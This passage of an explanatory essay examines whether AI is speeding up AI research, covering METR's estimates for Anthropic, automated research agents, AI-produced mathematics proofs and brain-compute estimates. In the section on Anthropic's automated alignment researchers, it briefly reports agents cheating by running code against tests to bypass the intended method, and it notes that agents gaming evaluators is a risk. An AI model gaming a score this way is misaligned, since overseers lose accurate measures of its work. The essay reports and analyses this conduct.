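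| Moderately (elasticity 1) | 8 times | 50% | 2.83 |
| Easily (elasticity 2) | 4.8 times | 83% | 2.91 |

In the first row, other work holds the researchers back, so they spend little time coding and could produce eight times as much code only if AI made coding extremely fast. In the last row, extra code is so useful that they spend most of their time coding, so a much smaller speedup explains the same output. A programmer in the first row could accurately report coding 23 times as fast while getting less than three times as much research done.

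Lines of code are a poor measure of value, though, so Kwa adjusts for this. If AI helps less with important code than with routine code, the uplift is between 2.33 and 2.66. If AI also writes 1.83 times as many lines to do the same thing, a rough estimate from a METR experiment, the uplift falls to between 1.84 and 2.08. People may also use AI to write programs they wouldn't have bothered to write by hand, which would lower the figure, while help with tasks other than coding would raise it. Kwa settles on about 2.5, but others at METR disagree with his assumptions.

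A researcher's uplift is still larger than the resulting speedup in progress, because experiments need chips as well as people. With compute held constant, Greenblatt's formula gives progress 1.66 times as fast for an uplift of 2.5, and 1.77 times as fast for an uplift of 2.83. Doubling the pace of progress would require an uplift of about 3.5. The 1.66 and 1.77 figures are close to the 1.6 or 1.7 that METR's figures imply for AI's contribution. This agreement lends some support to both estimates, though they describe different months and Greenblatt's exponents are uncertain.

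By the same formula, a true 12-fold uplift would make progress almost four times as fast, about twice the acceleration that METR measured. Delay could explain part of the gap, since work done in October improves models that finish training later. Exaggeration probably explains much of the rest. In a METR trial in early 2025, software developers believed AI had made them about 20 per cent faster when it had made them about 20 per cent slower. Kwa attributes that error partly to the developers' inexperience with AI, which Anthropic's staff do not share, but the trial shows that people can badly misjudge their own speed.

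The same problem arose with the spring survey in which staff reported a fourfold uplift. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* asks how Anthropic worded the question and how long people spent answering it, and suggests that the company leave such surveys out of its system cards if it does not find them informative. Under Greenblatt's formula, a real fourfold uplift would make progress 2.1 times as fast. But in April Anthropic described its acceleration as "well short of" a doubling, so under that formula it can't have believed the survey's figure.

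### Whether Anthropic has met its own threshold

Anthropic's acceleration threshold is a doubling of progress that is plausibly due in substantial part to AI. METR had pressed the company about acceleration for months. In May, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's February risk report and objected that its argument did not account for a large acceleration before full automation. METR also criticized the staff survey behind the argument for its size, its framing and its coarse answer options. Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no" when it summarized the results.

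Anthropic said in the public version of its August risk report that AI was making its research significantly faster, but "not yet by a factor of ...". It was fairly confident that the speedup of 2025 had come mainly from causes other than AI. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares this with the private version that METR read. In the private version, Anthropic's central estimate was just below two. The company thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but added that the overall factor could plausibly exceed two.

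METR published its response on the same day as its assessment. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the models Anthropic had on 15 July posed little risk of catastrophe, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. METR calculated that one indicator in the private report implied an acceleration of 1.97. According to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*, METR thought "roughly two" would have told readers more than Anthropic's "less than two", and that the public report "overall understates" the acceleration. The difference between 1.97 and 2 is much smaller than the uncertainty in these estimates. Anthropic's wording may have been accurate, but it suggested a comfortable margin below two that the private figures did not show.

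Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, adds that most of the relevant researchers at METR and Anthropic lean towards thinking the company had not crossed the threshold by July. He then traces the company's position through three versions of its prospectus, the document a company files before selling shares to the public. On 26 October, Anthropic warned investors that it might not notice a significant acceleration until after it had happened. On 2 November, it admitted that this had already occurred. In the amended text, Anthropic also said that it "may imminently meet" the threshold.

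On 10 November, Anthropic announced in a second amendment that it had met the threshold. It based the decision on what it expected from future models and on its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed in current models. It also deleted a sentence saying it had not designated any current model as exceeding the threshold.

A day earlier, Anthropic had dated the system card for Mythos 5.2, then its newest released model. In it, the company said it did not consider the model to have met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". Zinner explains that the two positions are compatible because the system card's assessment concerns a single model, while the other position concerns the direction of the company's research. Anthropic also judged that Mythos 5.2 did not seem close to replacing all its research scientists and engineers, which would have met the policy's other condition.

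There is good reason to count forecasts, because benchmark scores rise only after the research behind them is finished, and a company that waited for a clear trend would make its safety decisions late. But outsiders can't examine Anthropic's forecast. Zinner points out that Anthropic did not say which future models it had in mind, how much acceleration it expected from them or when, and it redacted forecasts for future models from METR's assessment. The determination is therefore good evidence of what Anthropic believes, but it adds little to METR's measurements as evidence that progress has doubled.

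Ajeya Cotra of METR concluded from her colleagues' assessment and the policy that Anthropic appeared to have already crossed the threshold. That conclusion is less certain given the published numbers. METR's interval of 1.5 to 2.8 extends well below two. The policy also requires twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed significantly, which may be higher than the average rate METR used for comparison.

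The threshold is also a poor guide to total speed because it excludes gains from buying more chips. Kwa calculates that if compute grew eightfold in two years and researchers' uplift reached 3.5, AI research could be moving about five times as fast by the time AI's own contribution reached a doubling.

Meeting the threshold commits Anthropic to further precautions. It plans to record all critical AI development work and to use AI to watch for dangerous behaviour by insiders, whether people or AI systems. It also plans more security research and more systematic testing of its models. Its policy recommends stricter precautions for the whole industry, but Anthropic says it cannot commit to following those on its own.

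### Automation indexes and research interns

In a September post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic published an index of how much of its AI research Claude "leads", meaning that Claude carries the work forward under human supervision. The share rose from under 1 per cent in February 2026 to 26 per cent in August. Anthropic defined the index, measured it, and used its own models to rate the work. If those models tend to overestimate what an AI did, the whole series would be too high, though a constant bias could not by itself explain such a steep increase.

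Todd extrapolated from Anthropic's data and concluded, in remarks that Mowshowitz quotes, that Claude would lead the company's research by mid-2027 and might do nearly all of it by the end of that year. The date depends heavily on the shape of the curve. A straight line through the February and August figures reaches 100 per cent around February 2028. An S-shaped curve through the same points, taking the first as exactly 1 per cent, passes 90 per cent by February 2027. Two points aren't enough to determine which curve is right. Automation could also slow near the end if the remaining tasks are the hardest.

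On 6 September, OpenAI said in *Research acceleration* (2026) that it had achieved its goal of an "automated research intern", which it defines as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days, under human direction. OpenAI measured this itself, and it said that people still set its research priorities. *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026), from the news site Help Net Security, reports that over half of the agents' successful tasks of four to eight hours still needed human intervention. Such a system can save a lot of time, but a company could not leave it unsupervised. OpenAI's next target is an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

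OpenAI reported in July that the share of its research compute used to run coding models had grown a hundredfold. Heavy use suggests that its researchers find the systems valuable, but it does not show how much faster research is going, because agents can use large amounts of computing on failed attempts or unimportant tasks.

### Reasons to doubt the acceleration

Naam argues the sceptical case from the companies' own numbers. In *Where's the 'intelligence explosion'?*, published in September, he read OpenAI's results on real research tasks as flat. He later estimated time horizons of 16 minutes or less for OpenAI and Google. If he is right on both points, scores on tidy benchmarks greatly overstate how close the companies are to automating research.

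Short horizons alone are compatible with METR's finding, because a researcher who checks each result can gain a lot from a tool that is reliable for only 15 minutes at a time, and METR also describes AI mainly as an assistant. A flat trend is harder to reconcile with the finding. If index scores rise but performance on real research does not, the feedback loop behind an intelligence explosion is incomplete. But Naam's figures come from OpenAI and Google, while METR studied Anthropic, so the companies may differ. The best test would be to give several generations of one company's models the same real research tasks.

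METR shares part of Naam's concern and says that its focus on easily checked tasks may exaggerate the acceleration. But it also gives reasons why it could be underestimating the acceleration. Some growth rates seem to have risen further in recent months, more automation could speed up progress again, and growth in the index has sometimes understated the models' growing real-world effect.

The period METR used for comparison is another weakness. METR says there are reasons to think that Anthropic improved unusually slowly between 2023 and 2025, which would exaggerate any later acceleration. If the company's normal rate was a third higher than the rate METR measured, the acceleration falls from 1.9 to about 1.4, the same as the estimate that includes other companies' models. Progress would still have sped up, but not enough to meet Anthropic's threshold.

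Anthropic also has a financial interest in the result. It filed its original prospectus, *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), with the US securities regulator on 26 October, three days before METR finished its work. According to KSL, the initial stock offering could be the largest ever. Investors might pay more for a company whose products speed up its own research. But Anthropic's August report erred in the other direction, and its prospectus describes the acceleration as a risk that people might be unable to understand or control. A wish to impress investors would help explain why the company welcomed the study, but it explains the numbers less well, unless Anthropic chose its data to mislead METR.

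METR is not wholly independent either. It is funded by donations and accepts no payment for its evaluations, but AI companies give it free access to their models, and it will need their cooperation for future studies. It therefore has a reason to stay on good terms with Anthropic, though it publicly criticized the company's risk reports twice this year.

### What people still do

Staff told METR that AI speeds up research mainly by assisting people, although there are signs that fully autonomous contributions will soon play a larger part. McCandlish summarized METR's view as saying that AI cannot yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own. Anthropic had said in April that the acceleration was concentrated in carrying out engineering work and less in research judgement.

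Full automation would require that judgement, which includes deciding which problems matter, choosing experiments and recognizing when a result is misleading. AI would also need to be reliable enough for people to stop checking its work. Either ability could improve quickly, and METR saw no shortage of ideas, data or computing that would prevent further progress over the next 12 months. But METR says it is not confident in that finding, and its view of the possible bottlenecks changed several times as Anthropic provided more detail.

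## What automated discovery proves

A discovery contributes to an intelligence explosion only if it makes the next AI system better or cheaper to build, as a faster way to train a language model would. The list of advances that prompted Musk's July post included solutions to open mathematical problems. Such lists are used to argue that the singularity has begun because machines now make discoveries, which only people used to do. A proof about prime numbers does not directly improve the next AI system, though it may reveal abilities that would also help with AI research.

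Machine discovery is also decades old. In 1981, Douglas Lenat's program Eurisko, which could revise its own rules of thumb, designed the winning fleet in a war-game tournament. In 2009, the robot scientist Adam identified the functions of several yeast genes. No runaway improvement in AI followed either result.

### AlphaEvolve

AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind introduced in May 2025, is among the best-documented cases of AI improving the means of building AI. A person first describes the problem in words, supplies a simple starting program and usually writes an evaluator, which is code that scores each candidate program.

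*Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) compares the next stage to natural selection. In each round, a language model changes some of the better programs so far, and the evaluator runs and scores each new version. *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026) explains that only the top-ranking correct programs go into the database that supplies the model's next examples. The system also keeps some variety among the programs so that one early success does not crowd out unusual ideas.

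Suppose an engineer wants a faster kernel, a small program that performs one kind of calculation on a chip. The evaluator can run each candidate, confirm that it gives the right numbers and time it. Most of the model's suggestions can be useless, because rejecting one takes very little computing time. The language model does not improve during this process. The feedback loop closes only when somebody uses the winning program to build or train a later model.

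Google's AI has slightly sped up the training of its own successors. In 2025, Novikov and colleagues reported that their system, AlphaEvolve, had made an important kernel used in model training 23 per cent faster, which cut the training time of Google's Gemini models by 1 per cent. Gemini models had proposed the changes. AlphaEvolve also found a better rule for assigning jobs to machines in Google's data centres, which recovered an average of 0.7 per cent of the company's worldwide computing resources. It simplified an arithmetic circuit for a coming generation of Google's AI chips as well, but the team gave no percentage for this saving, and other design software found the same simplification later in the process.

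These figures also show how far the loop was from running away. If a 23 per cent faster kernel saves 1 per cent of training time, that kernel took up only about a twentieth of the total, so even an instantaneous version would have saved about 5 per cent. Algorithmic efficiency triples each year on the estimate that Cunningham and colleagues used. Reaching that rate with savings of 1 per cent would take about 110 of them a year:

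ln 3 ÷ −ln 0.99 ≈ 109

Google may have found many more such savings since 2025, but a runaway depends on each one making the next easier to find, and the published figures do not show that.

Other researchers have used the method widely since then. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* mentions new results on how hard it is to find even approximate solutions to problems such as planning the shortest round trip. The 2026 encryption study applied AlphaEvolve to code that runs on Google's chips and computes on encrypted data. An open-source imitation, *CodeEvolve* (2025), matched or beat AlphaEvolve's published results on five of nine benchmarks, so the method does not depend on one company's private system.

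Automated discovery still requires a lot of human work. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) describes how experts using AlphaEvolve spent many months refining their goals, because they discovered a problem's hidden constraints only when they saw the system's output. A program that satisfies the evaluator may be useless if the evaluator omits something the expert took for granted.

### Agents that attempt whole research projects

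AlphaEvolve improves a program for a goal that a person has chosen. Other systems are meant to carry out a whole research project, from the idea to the finished paper. In 2025 the Tokyo company Sakana AI submitted three papers produced by the second version of its system, The AI Scientist, to a workshop at a leading machine-learning conference, with the organizers' agreement. Reviewers scored one highly enough for acceptance, and Sakana then withdrew it as planned. Workshops accept a larger share of papers than the main conference does, and a paper can pass review without improving any AI system.

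Anthropic's experiment with "automated alignment researchers", published in April 2026, set a problem with a clear score. The researchers wanted a strong model to learn from a weaker one without picking up its mistakes, since people may one day have to supervise AI that is more capable than they are. They measured success by the share of the performance gap recovered:

share recovered = (strong model's score after weak teaching − weak model's score) ÷ (strong model's best possible score − weak model's score)

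Two human researchers spent seven days on the problem and recovered 23 per cent of the gap. Nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 then worked for another five days, a total of about 800 hours, and recovered 97 per cent at a cost of about $18,000. The copies shared their findings and received a score for each method they tried.

The agents clearly beat the people at the task as Anthropic had set it, though Anthropic had deliberately chosen a problem that was unusually easy to score. When Anthropic used its normal training system to try the agents' best method on Claude Sonnet 4, it found no statistically significant improvement. Some agents also found ways to cheat. One found it could get the right answer by running code against tests, which made the weak teacher unnecessary.

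In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) gave less well-defined questions to agents running Claude Opus 4.8. The questions came from unpublished research at NeurIPS, one of the main machine-learning conferences, so the agents could not recall the answers. The agents did all the engineering, but the researchers who did the original work rejected both results. A run with GPT-5.6 Sol on one of the papers had a similar outcome.

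In both cases, agents that could do all the engineering did not produce research that experts on the question would accept. This result is informative, but two cases are too few to support a failure rate, and people who have already answered a question may judge a different approach harshly.

### Mathematics from May to October 2026

Mathematicians and AI companies have reported many more discoveries about the world, above all in mathematics. On 20 May, OpenAI announced that a language model had disproved Paul Erdős's unit distance conjecture, which had been open for 80 years. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* describes the conjecture as the first somewhat famous problem to be resolved this way.

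OpenAI followed this with *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, a set of results from an early version of its Astra model. OpenAI put the cost at roughly $2,000, which Willison (2026) took to mean per solution. He pointed out that OpenAI had not disclosed how many other problems it had spent that much on without solving them. Solving ten problems out of ten would suggest a very different ability from solving ten out of several thousand.

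On 8 September, OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, one of seven Millennium Prize Problems for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offers $1 million each. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move. The problem is to determine whether a smooth flow in three dimensions must stay smooth, or whether some quantity can become infinite in finite time. OpenAI's argument gives an example of such a breakdown when a smooth external force acts on the fluid. Li and colleagues stress that it does not settle what happens without such a force. But the official description of the prize problem allows a breakdown under a smooth force as an answer, and the institute called the problem apparently settled while its own evaluation continues.

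OpenAI also translated the proof into Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every logical step. The model took about 88 hours to find the solution and another 17 for the translation and checking, according to Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI's AI solving problems that stumped researchers*. Klainerman repeats a report that as many as 10,000 agents took part, using many millions of dollars' worth of computing.

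A team led by Anders Hansen of the University of Cambridge later found that the Lean code does not correspond to OpenAI's written paper. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up* reports that Hansen thinks the code contains a solution, but not the one in the paper. OpenAI says its models may have found two distinct proofs. The computer check of the Lean code therefore does not guarantee that the proof in the paper is correct.

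How much of the work belongs to people is in dispute. The European Mathematical Society's *EMS statement on Navier–Stokes announcement* (2026) notes that the paper names OpenAI as its author, but that the paper also acknowledges that mathematicians and AI models produced it together. Computational Complexity's *Navier-Stokes and Lean* (2026) explains that hours before OpenAI's announcement, Tristan Buckmaster of New York University described progress he had made with Alpöge, which built on a research programme started by Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa. Buckmaster suggested that OpenAI's model might have drawn on his unpublished work, which OpenAI denies. In November he and Alpöge published a stronger solution.

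OpenAI made its largest release on 6 October, with 722 manuscripts grouped into 372 families of related results. Boursorama's *Un modèle mystérieux d'OpenAI réalise des avancées en mathématiques* reports that the company had given its model about 4,000 open problems. OpenAI therefore published fewer than one family for every ten problems. Each published result took on average the equivalent of about three hours of work by ChatGPT Pro.

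The most famous of these results concerned the Riemann zeta function, whose zeros determine how the prime numbers are distributed. The interesting zeros lie in a strip where the real part is between 0 and 1. According to the Riemann Hypothesis of 1859, they all have a real part of exactly 1/2. Before October, mathematicians could rule out zeros only in a margin at the edge of the strip that became thinner higher up. OpenAI's model produced a claimed proof that no zero at any height has a real part greater than 7/8. Alex Kontorovich, a number theorist at Rutgers University, said a human would have won an immediate Fields Medal for it.

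OpenAI withdrew three of its 722 manuscripts a day after releasing them. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reported that a wrong sign had invalidated the argument in one, and that the other two relied on it. The company also revised fourteen others. Three out of 722 is a low rate, but it covers only the errors people had found within a day.

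About 42 per cent of the main results come with Lean proofs, according to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026). McBurnett (2026), in *After the heroes*, downloaded all the proofs and found them internally consistent, though he says he understood none. For the rest, readers depend on experts' slower judgement. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), expects most to be correct or repairable, but some to contain errors, possibly serious ones. He also wants OpenAI to publish the problems on which its model failed. Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London looked at 30 manuscripts in his own field and thought seven relevant. According to Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026), only one had a Lean proof.

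On 26 October OpenAI announced three more results. One disproves the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a widely held assumption about how fast any algorithm could solve a certain kind of logical problem. This may be the year's most relevant theorem to the feedback loop, because AI research depends on fast algorithms. But an algorithm that is faster in theory is often no faster on problems of practical size. Another result concerns Yang–Mills theory, the subject of another Millennium problem. OpenAI has withheld the 1,147-page proof while five physicists consider it, so outsiders cannot check it.

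### The proof of the Riemann Hypothesis

Alpöge's proof was still unverified when Common Dreams said so in November. He released it on 20 November as 17 million lines of Lean code, and a day later the groups that maintain Lean and its main library, Mathlib, certified it as correct.

The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) lists four checks. Experts had already examined Mathlib's statement of the hypothesis to make sure it means what mathematicians mean by it. Dozens of people then compiled Alpöge's code without errors. Two independent tools confirmed that he had proved exactly Mathlib's statement and not some easier one. Several checking programs written in different programming languages also accepted the proof. Two of these programs come with a mathematical proof that they cannot accept a false argument, which guards against a flaw in Lean's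 own logic.

In a separate check at MIT, Sutherland found that the main theorems rest only on Lean's three standard axioms, with no hidden assumptions, according to unwire.hk's *黎曼猜想證明獲 Lean 社群正式認證 Claude 協助破解 167 年數學難題* (2026). His check also covers a generalized version of the hypothesis for Dirichlet L-functions, but not the broader conjectures about other functions. The theorem is therefore hard to doubt, since all these programs would have to miss the same error.

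Human understanding is much further behind. Alpöge did not publish a conventional paper, and he admits he released the argument before mastering the mathematics around it. IBTimes Australia's *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that, according to the Oxford mathematician James Maynard, no human yet fully understands the proof. One team has since compressed the code to about 76,000 lines, less than a two-hundredth of its original length, according to Datta's *Claude AI-led proof may have finally unlocked 167-year-old math riddle* (2026). The Clay institute still listed the problem as unsolved on 22 November. Its rules require publication, a wait of at least two years and general acceptance by mathematicians, and it has not decided how those rules apply to a proof that relies so heavily on AI.

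The main evidence for how Alpöge and Claude divided the work is Alpöge's own account, which Mowshowitz quotes at length in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*. Alpöge chose the direction. He was combining two ideas that worked in a simplified setting, and he steered the work towards the corresponding setting for the real problem. From then on, he writes, Claude "far outpaced" him. It made tens of suggestions that astonished him, including how long a certain chain of mathematical transformations had to be. His timeline begins with a result that OpenAI announced on 6 October and ends with the generalized hypothesis on 16 November, so the proof also grew out of a rival company's work.

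If this account is accurate, Claude supplied much of the invention as well as routine steps. But the account is not evidence that a machine chose and completed a research programme alone. Alpöge works for Anthropic, which went public in the week of his announcement, and nobody outside the company has published a complete record of the collaboration.

People might have proved this without AI. On the same day, Alessandro Maria Masullo released a 940-page draft proof that he had worked on for nearly twelve years without AI. The draft is incomplete, but his former doctoral adviser, Brian Conrad, considers it credible.

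### The disputed enzyme

On 23 September, Reuters reported Anthropic's statement that Claude had helped discover a new enzyme system. A research group in Copenhagen then told The New York Times that it had been studying the same system for four years and had shared its findings with Claude. If so, part of Claude's apparent discovery may have come from the researchers who had asked it for help.

Lean cannot settle such a dispute, because it only checks whether a result is true. Finding out who had the idea would require the full record of what the scientists told Claude and what Claude added. The enzyme may prove important for biology, but it does not improve any AI system, so it would not advance the feedback loop even if Claude deserved all the credit.

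### Why mathematics and code advance first

A reliable checker lets a model succeed through repetition. Suppose a model finds a correct proof in only 1 per cent of its attempts, and each attempt is independent of the others. Its chance of at least one success in *n* attempts is:

chance of success = 1 − 0.99^*n*

With 500 attempts, the chance of at least one correct proof is above 99 per cent, but about 495 of the proofs would be wrong, and many of those might look convincing. If the proofs are written in Lean, a computer can pick out the few correct ones. Otherwise, experts would have to read all 500, and the extra attempts might not be worth the effort. A computer can similarly check programs by running them and comparing the results with the expected ones.

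The same checkers supply automatic rewards for reinforcement learning. But checking an answer in biology may take months of laboratory work, and a novel has no answer to check.

Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* explains why circularity is not a serious problem when Lean, itself a computer program, checks a language model's work. A language model is statistical and can be persuasively wrong, while Lean's checker applies fixed logical rules to every step. Programmers have also written several versions of the checker in different languages, and the same bug is unlikely to appear in all of them.

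A checker can still confirm a proof of the wrong statement. Hansen's finding about Navier–Stokes is an example, and it is why the Lean communities carefully compared Alpöge's theorem with the official statement. Somebody has to make sure that the formal question is the intended one. In mathematics this is usually a small part of the work, because a theorem's statement may fit on a page even when its proof fills thousands.

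### Whether AI research can be checked in the same way

After the Riemann proof, Yudkowsky argued that the methods behind it should make AI very good at "anything you can definitely test", including making AI better at making AI. If he is right, the proof is a warning about that feedback loop, even though a result about prime numbers does not itself improve AI.

Much AI research does produce numbers, such as the speed of a kernel or the error of a model trained with a new method on text it has not seen. Researchers can try many ideas on small models before they pay to train a large one. The alignment agents made rapid progress under these conditions. A discovery in AI research also does not need to be intelligible. The philosophers De Toffoli and Duede argue in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph* that a real proof must give people insight, and that Alpöge's so far does not. Even if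 we accept their definition, a company can benefit from a faster training method without anyone knowing why it works.

The timing of the Riemann proof also supports Yudkowsky. Terence Tao, a leading mathematician, had suggested "maybe 2050" only 35 days earlier, and forecasters on Metaculus expected a proof around 2035. An event that surprised so many informed people should change our estimate of what AI can do. It is less clear that it should change our view of how AI is improving, because human researchers could also have produced the proof by training models intensively on mathematics, which is easy to check.

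Checking a training method can also take far more time and computing power than checking a proof. Lean's users checked 17 million lines in about a day. To learn whether a new method improves a leading model, a company may have to train one, which takes weeks or months and thousands of chips. A single machine can run 1,440 one-minute tests a day, but a company can run only about 17 three-week tests a year one after another on the same equipment. Testing on small models is faster, but while a proof is valid on every computer, a method that works on a small model may not improve a larger one. The best method found by Anthropic's agents gave no clear gain on Claude Sonnet 4.

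AI researchers also have no equivalent of Mathlib's agreed statement of the Riemann Hypothesis. "Make the model more capable" is not a precise goal, and every test is a proxy for something broader. Agents that search hard for a high score will find ways to raise it without meeting the goal, as some of the alignment agents did within days. Better search finds more proofs in mathematics, but in AI research it may also find more ways to fool the evaluator, unless people keep improving the evaluator.

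Klainerman objects more broadly that solving problems is different from inventing the concepts that make later problems solvable. Niels Henrik Abel proved in the 1820s that no general formula using only arithmetic and roots solves equations of the fifth degree. Évariste Galois then explained why, with a theory of symmetry that transformed algebra. Klainerman expects the equivalent advances in AI, such as new ideas and fundamental changes in design, to still depend on humans for the foreseeable future. Alpöge's account is some evidence against such a sharp distinction, since Claude seems to have contributed ideas as well as calculation. But nobody can tell whether the proof contains anything like Galois's theory until mathematicians have fully understood it.

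AI research probably lies between mathematics and biology in how easily its results can be checked. Faster code is nearly as easy to check as a proof, while a choice of research direction may take years to judge. Anthropic, describing its own speedup, said AI had helped more with engineering than with research judgement, which fits this division.

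## How much computing a human-level machine needs

Klainerman expects the next big advances in AI to depend on human ideas. Another school of forecasters thought the ideas would follow once computers were powerful enough. They estimated how many operations the human brain performs each second, then extrapolated how much computing a fixed sum would buy to estimate the year when machines would match the brain.

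The argument over whether AI lacks ideas or hardware is more than fifty years old. In *Robot Predictions Evolution*, Hans Moravec (2004), a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, recalls that in the early 1970s his adviser, the AI pioneer John McCarthy, thought existing computers were fast enough for human-level AI. McCarthy believed the field lacked theory, and joked that it needed two Newtons and three Einsteins. Moravec was then trying to make a computer see in three dimensions. The machine was far too slow even for that, so he concluded that AI needed vastly more computing power. LeCun's view today is close to McCarthy's.

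### Scaling up from the retina

The retina, the layer of nerve tissue at the back of the eye, gave Moravec a way to convert nerve tissue into computing, because engineers had already written programs that did a similar job. He took the retina to report edges and movement at about a million points, ten times a second. A robot-vision program needed about 100 instructions for each of those reports, and the brain is about 100,000 times as large as the retina. Moravec (1998), in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, multiplied these figures:

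retina: 1,000,000 × 10 × 100 = 10^9 instructions per second

brain: 10^9 × 100,000 = 10^14 instructions per second

Moravec found some support for his estimate in chess. When Deep Blue beat Kasparov, its special chips did the work of an ordinary computer running about 3 × 10^12 instructions a second, a thirtieth of Moravec's figure for the brain. He thought Kasparov could plausibly apply about that fraction of his brainpower to chess. But nobody had measured the fraction, so the match is weak evidence for the estimate.

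His own estimate had risen a hundredfold since 1974, when he got 10^12 by comparing switching in the brain with switching in circuits. In the 1980s he scaled up from the retina by number of neurons and got 10^13. He later scaled by volume instead, because neurons in the brain tend to be much larger than those in the retina, and got 10^14. Two reasonable ways of scaling therefore give estimates that differ by a factor of ten.

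Moravec also assumed that the retina only detects edges and movement. Carlsmith reviewed this and other methods for the foundation Open Philanthropy in *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (2020), after consulting more than 30 experts. In his summary, *New Report on How Much Computational Power It Takes to Match the Human Brain* (2020), he notes that the retina also anticipates motion, signals when something expected fails to appear, and adapts to changes in light. Neural networks that predict the retina's signals more fully use perhaps 10^13 to 10^14 FLOP per second for the retina alone, at least 10,000 times Moravec's figure. Scaling up from these networks gives 10^16 to 10^20 FLOP per second for the whole brain. Carlsmith gives this range little weight because such networks may do far more arithmetic than the task requires.

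Carlsmith tried the same approach, which he calls the functional method, on the part of the brain that processes vision. A network that recognizes objects in photographs uses about 10^9 FLOP per image. People can recognize about ten images a second, so matching them takes 10^10 FLOP per second, before any allowance for what people do better. Depending on that allowance and on how much of the brain the task occupies, matching the whole brain would take between 10^13 and 3 × 10^17 FLOP per second. He describes his estimates of the allowance and of the task's share of the brain as "very made-up".

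### Counting signals between neurons

Other estimates start from the brain's parts. Neurons signal to one another across junctions called synapses, so one can multiply the number of neurons by the synapses on each, the signals per second and the information in each signal. Bostrom (1998), in *How Long Before Superintelligence?*, used these values:

10^11 neurons × 5,000 synapses × 100 signals per second × 5 bits = 2.5 × 10^17

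He rounded this to 10^17 and treated it as close to an upper limit, because neurons often fire in large groups that carry the same message. He used Moravec's 10^14 as his lower estimate.

Kurzweil did a similar calculation in 1999. He assumed 1,000 connections per neuron and 200 calculations per second on each connection, and got 2 × 10^16 calculations per second. In *The Singularity Is Near*, he later put the requirement at 10^16 and acknowledged that some estimates were a hundred times lower.

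Carlsmith gives most weight to this approach, which he calls the mechanistic method. But he thinks neurons fire only about 0.1 to 1 times a second, much less often than Bostrom assumed. The brain has 10^14 to 10^15 synapses, so together they receive 10^13 to 10^15 signals a second. Allowing 1 to 100 FLOP for the effect of each signal gives 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP per second. The upper figure leaves some room for learning and for complicated behaviour inside each neuron.

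Carlsmith's limit method starts from energy. The brain runs on about 20 watts, and physics sets a minimum energy for erasing one bit of information. An ideal computer with that power supply could perform at most about 7 × 10^21 ordinary operations a second, even if each operation erased only a single bit. The brain may not work by erasing bits, so the figure is not a strict upper limit, but he thinks matching the brain is unlikely to take more.

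The communication method compares how quickly brains and computers move information. Christiano's comparison suggests 10^14 or less, and another suggests 10^16 to 3 × 10^17. Carlsmith did not check either in detail.

He thinks it more likely than not that 10^15 FLOP per second is enough to do what the brain does, given the right software, and he puts the chance that it takes more than 10^21 at below 10 per cent. These are estimates of how much would be enough. The minimum may be lower, and studying the brain alone can't establish it, because the brain is only one way of doing the task.

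Some researchers, including Tim Dettmers, who works on efficient neural networks, defend much higher figures. *Comments on The Singularity is Nowhere Near* replies that Dettmers assumes engineers will find no shortcuts. Evolution had to build a brain that could run on 20 watts and fit through the birth canal, so some of its complexity may save energy and space without adding intelligence. This is a fair reason to doubt the highest estimates, but it doesn't provide a better one.

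### Emulating a particular brain

A machine could match a person's abilities without working like a brain. Emulating a brain, which means reproducing its workings in software, could take far more computing. Anders Sandberg and Bostrom estimated how much in a 2008 report for the Future of Humanity Institute. Their estimate depends on how much biological detail matters. A model of neurons that fire and pass on signals would need 10^18 FLOP per second. Modelling the electrical behaviour of every small segment of every neuron would need 10^22, and adding the cell's chemistry would need 10^25. According to AI Impacts (2015), a research group that studies AI forecasts, participants at Sandberg and Bostrom's workshop considered these three levels of detail the most plausible.

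The lowest of these figures, 10^18 FLOP per second, contains either an error or an unexplained reduction. Sandberg and Bostrom list 10^15 connections, 10 FLOP for each, and 1,000 updates a second, which multiply to 10^19. The tenfold difference matters little here, because the three levels span a factor of ten million.

Emulation also needs a way to scan a brain in enough detail and an understanding of what the scan shows. *Monte Carlo model of brain emulation development* (Sandberg, 2014) simulated many combinations of progress in scanning, neuroscience and computing. It found a significant chance of success before 2064, if emulation is feasible at all. Anyone who thinks human-level AI must copy the brain therefore has good reason to expect a wait of decades, but no leading AI company is building its models that way.

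### What a large cluster could match

A current AI chip performs roughly 10^15 operations a second at the low precision that AI uses. A cluster of 200,000 such chips performs about 2 × 10^20, which is 20,000 times Kurzweil's figure for one brain. The next table compares the cluster with the other estimates.

| Estimate for one brain | Operations per second | Brains matched by 2 × 10^20 |
|---|---|---|
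| Moravec, 1998 | 10^14 | 2,000,000 |
| Carlsmith, more likely than not enough | 10^15 | 200,000 |
| Kurzweil, 2005 | 10^16 | 20,000 |
| Bostrom, 1998, upper estimate | 10^17 | 2,000 |
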